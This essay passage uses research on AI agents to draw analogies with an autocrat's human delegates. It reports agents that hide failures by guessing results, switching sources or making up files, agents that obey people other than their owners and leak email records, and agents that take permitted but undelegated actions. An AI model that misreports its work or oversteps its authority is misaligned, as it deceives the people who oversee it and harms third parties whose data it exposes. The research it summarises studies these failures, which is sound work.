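An automated delegate that follows instructions can still misreport what it did. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) built on 11 language models. When something prevented the agents from doing a task properly, they typically hid the failure by guessing at results, using a different source from the one specified, or making up files. Changing their instructions to discourage this helped only a little.

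The result looks a lot like a county official's report of grain that doesn't exist, though the motive must be different. A ruler could make his human officials more truthful by no longer punishing bad news, but he couldn't count on this to work with the agents. Their developers would probably have to train them differently.

Errors can also build up when nobody is hiding anything. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) simulated long delegated tasks in 52 professional fields and found that even leading models corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content. The errors were sparse but severe, so spot checks can easily miss them. In a 100-page report with five badly wrong pages, someone who reads ten pages at random has a 58% chance of missing all five.

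The damage was greater in longer documents and longer tasks. Copies of an AI would avoid some of it if they all read the ruler's original order, but the ruler can't read a million original reports, so a person or an AI has to shorten them.

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) compared six models in games where agents decided how many tokens to contribute. Without a manager or any communication, Claude cooperated every time and Qwen, a Chinese model, never did. Qwen also made 143 explicit promises and broke 13% of them, roughly ten times the rate of any other model. Differences this large could help a ruler choose a more honest model, though one that keeps its promises about tokens may not report a famine honestly.

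### Agents that go too far

A loyal delegate must obey only his master. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), AI agents carried out most requests from people who weren't their owners, and handed over 124 email records. They refused only requests that looked obviously suspicious. An autocrat who valued such an agent for its obedience might find that it also obeyed other people, such as his spy chief.

Agents can also go beyond what anyone asked of them. In the experiments in *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026), agents sometimes took actions that their permissions allowed but nobody had delegated to them. Even the newer models that declined such actions did not do so reliably. Outside experiments, a developer's own agents acted beyond their authorised scope in the attack on Hugging Face.

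A company's failure to control its agents is evidence that control is difficult, but it isn't evidence that the agents would side with a ruler's enemies. These agents were not comparable to Kim Jae-gyu, the intelligence chief who shot Park Chung-hee. Poor control could still harm a ruler, because an agent ordered to find out what a neighbouring government is planning might cause a diplomatic crisis that he never wanted.

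Stalin's deputies asked him about bridges and cars because they feared blame. An AI agent has no such fear, so it may consult the ruler too rarely, and the ruler may learn of a decision only when a neighbouring government complains about it.
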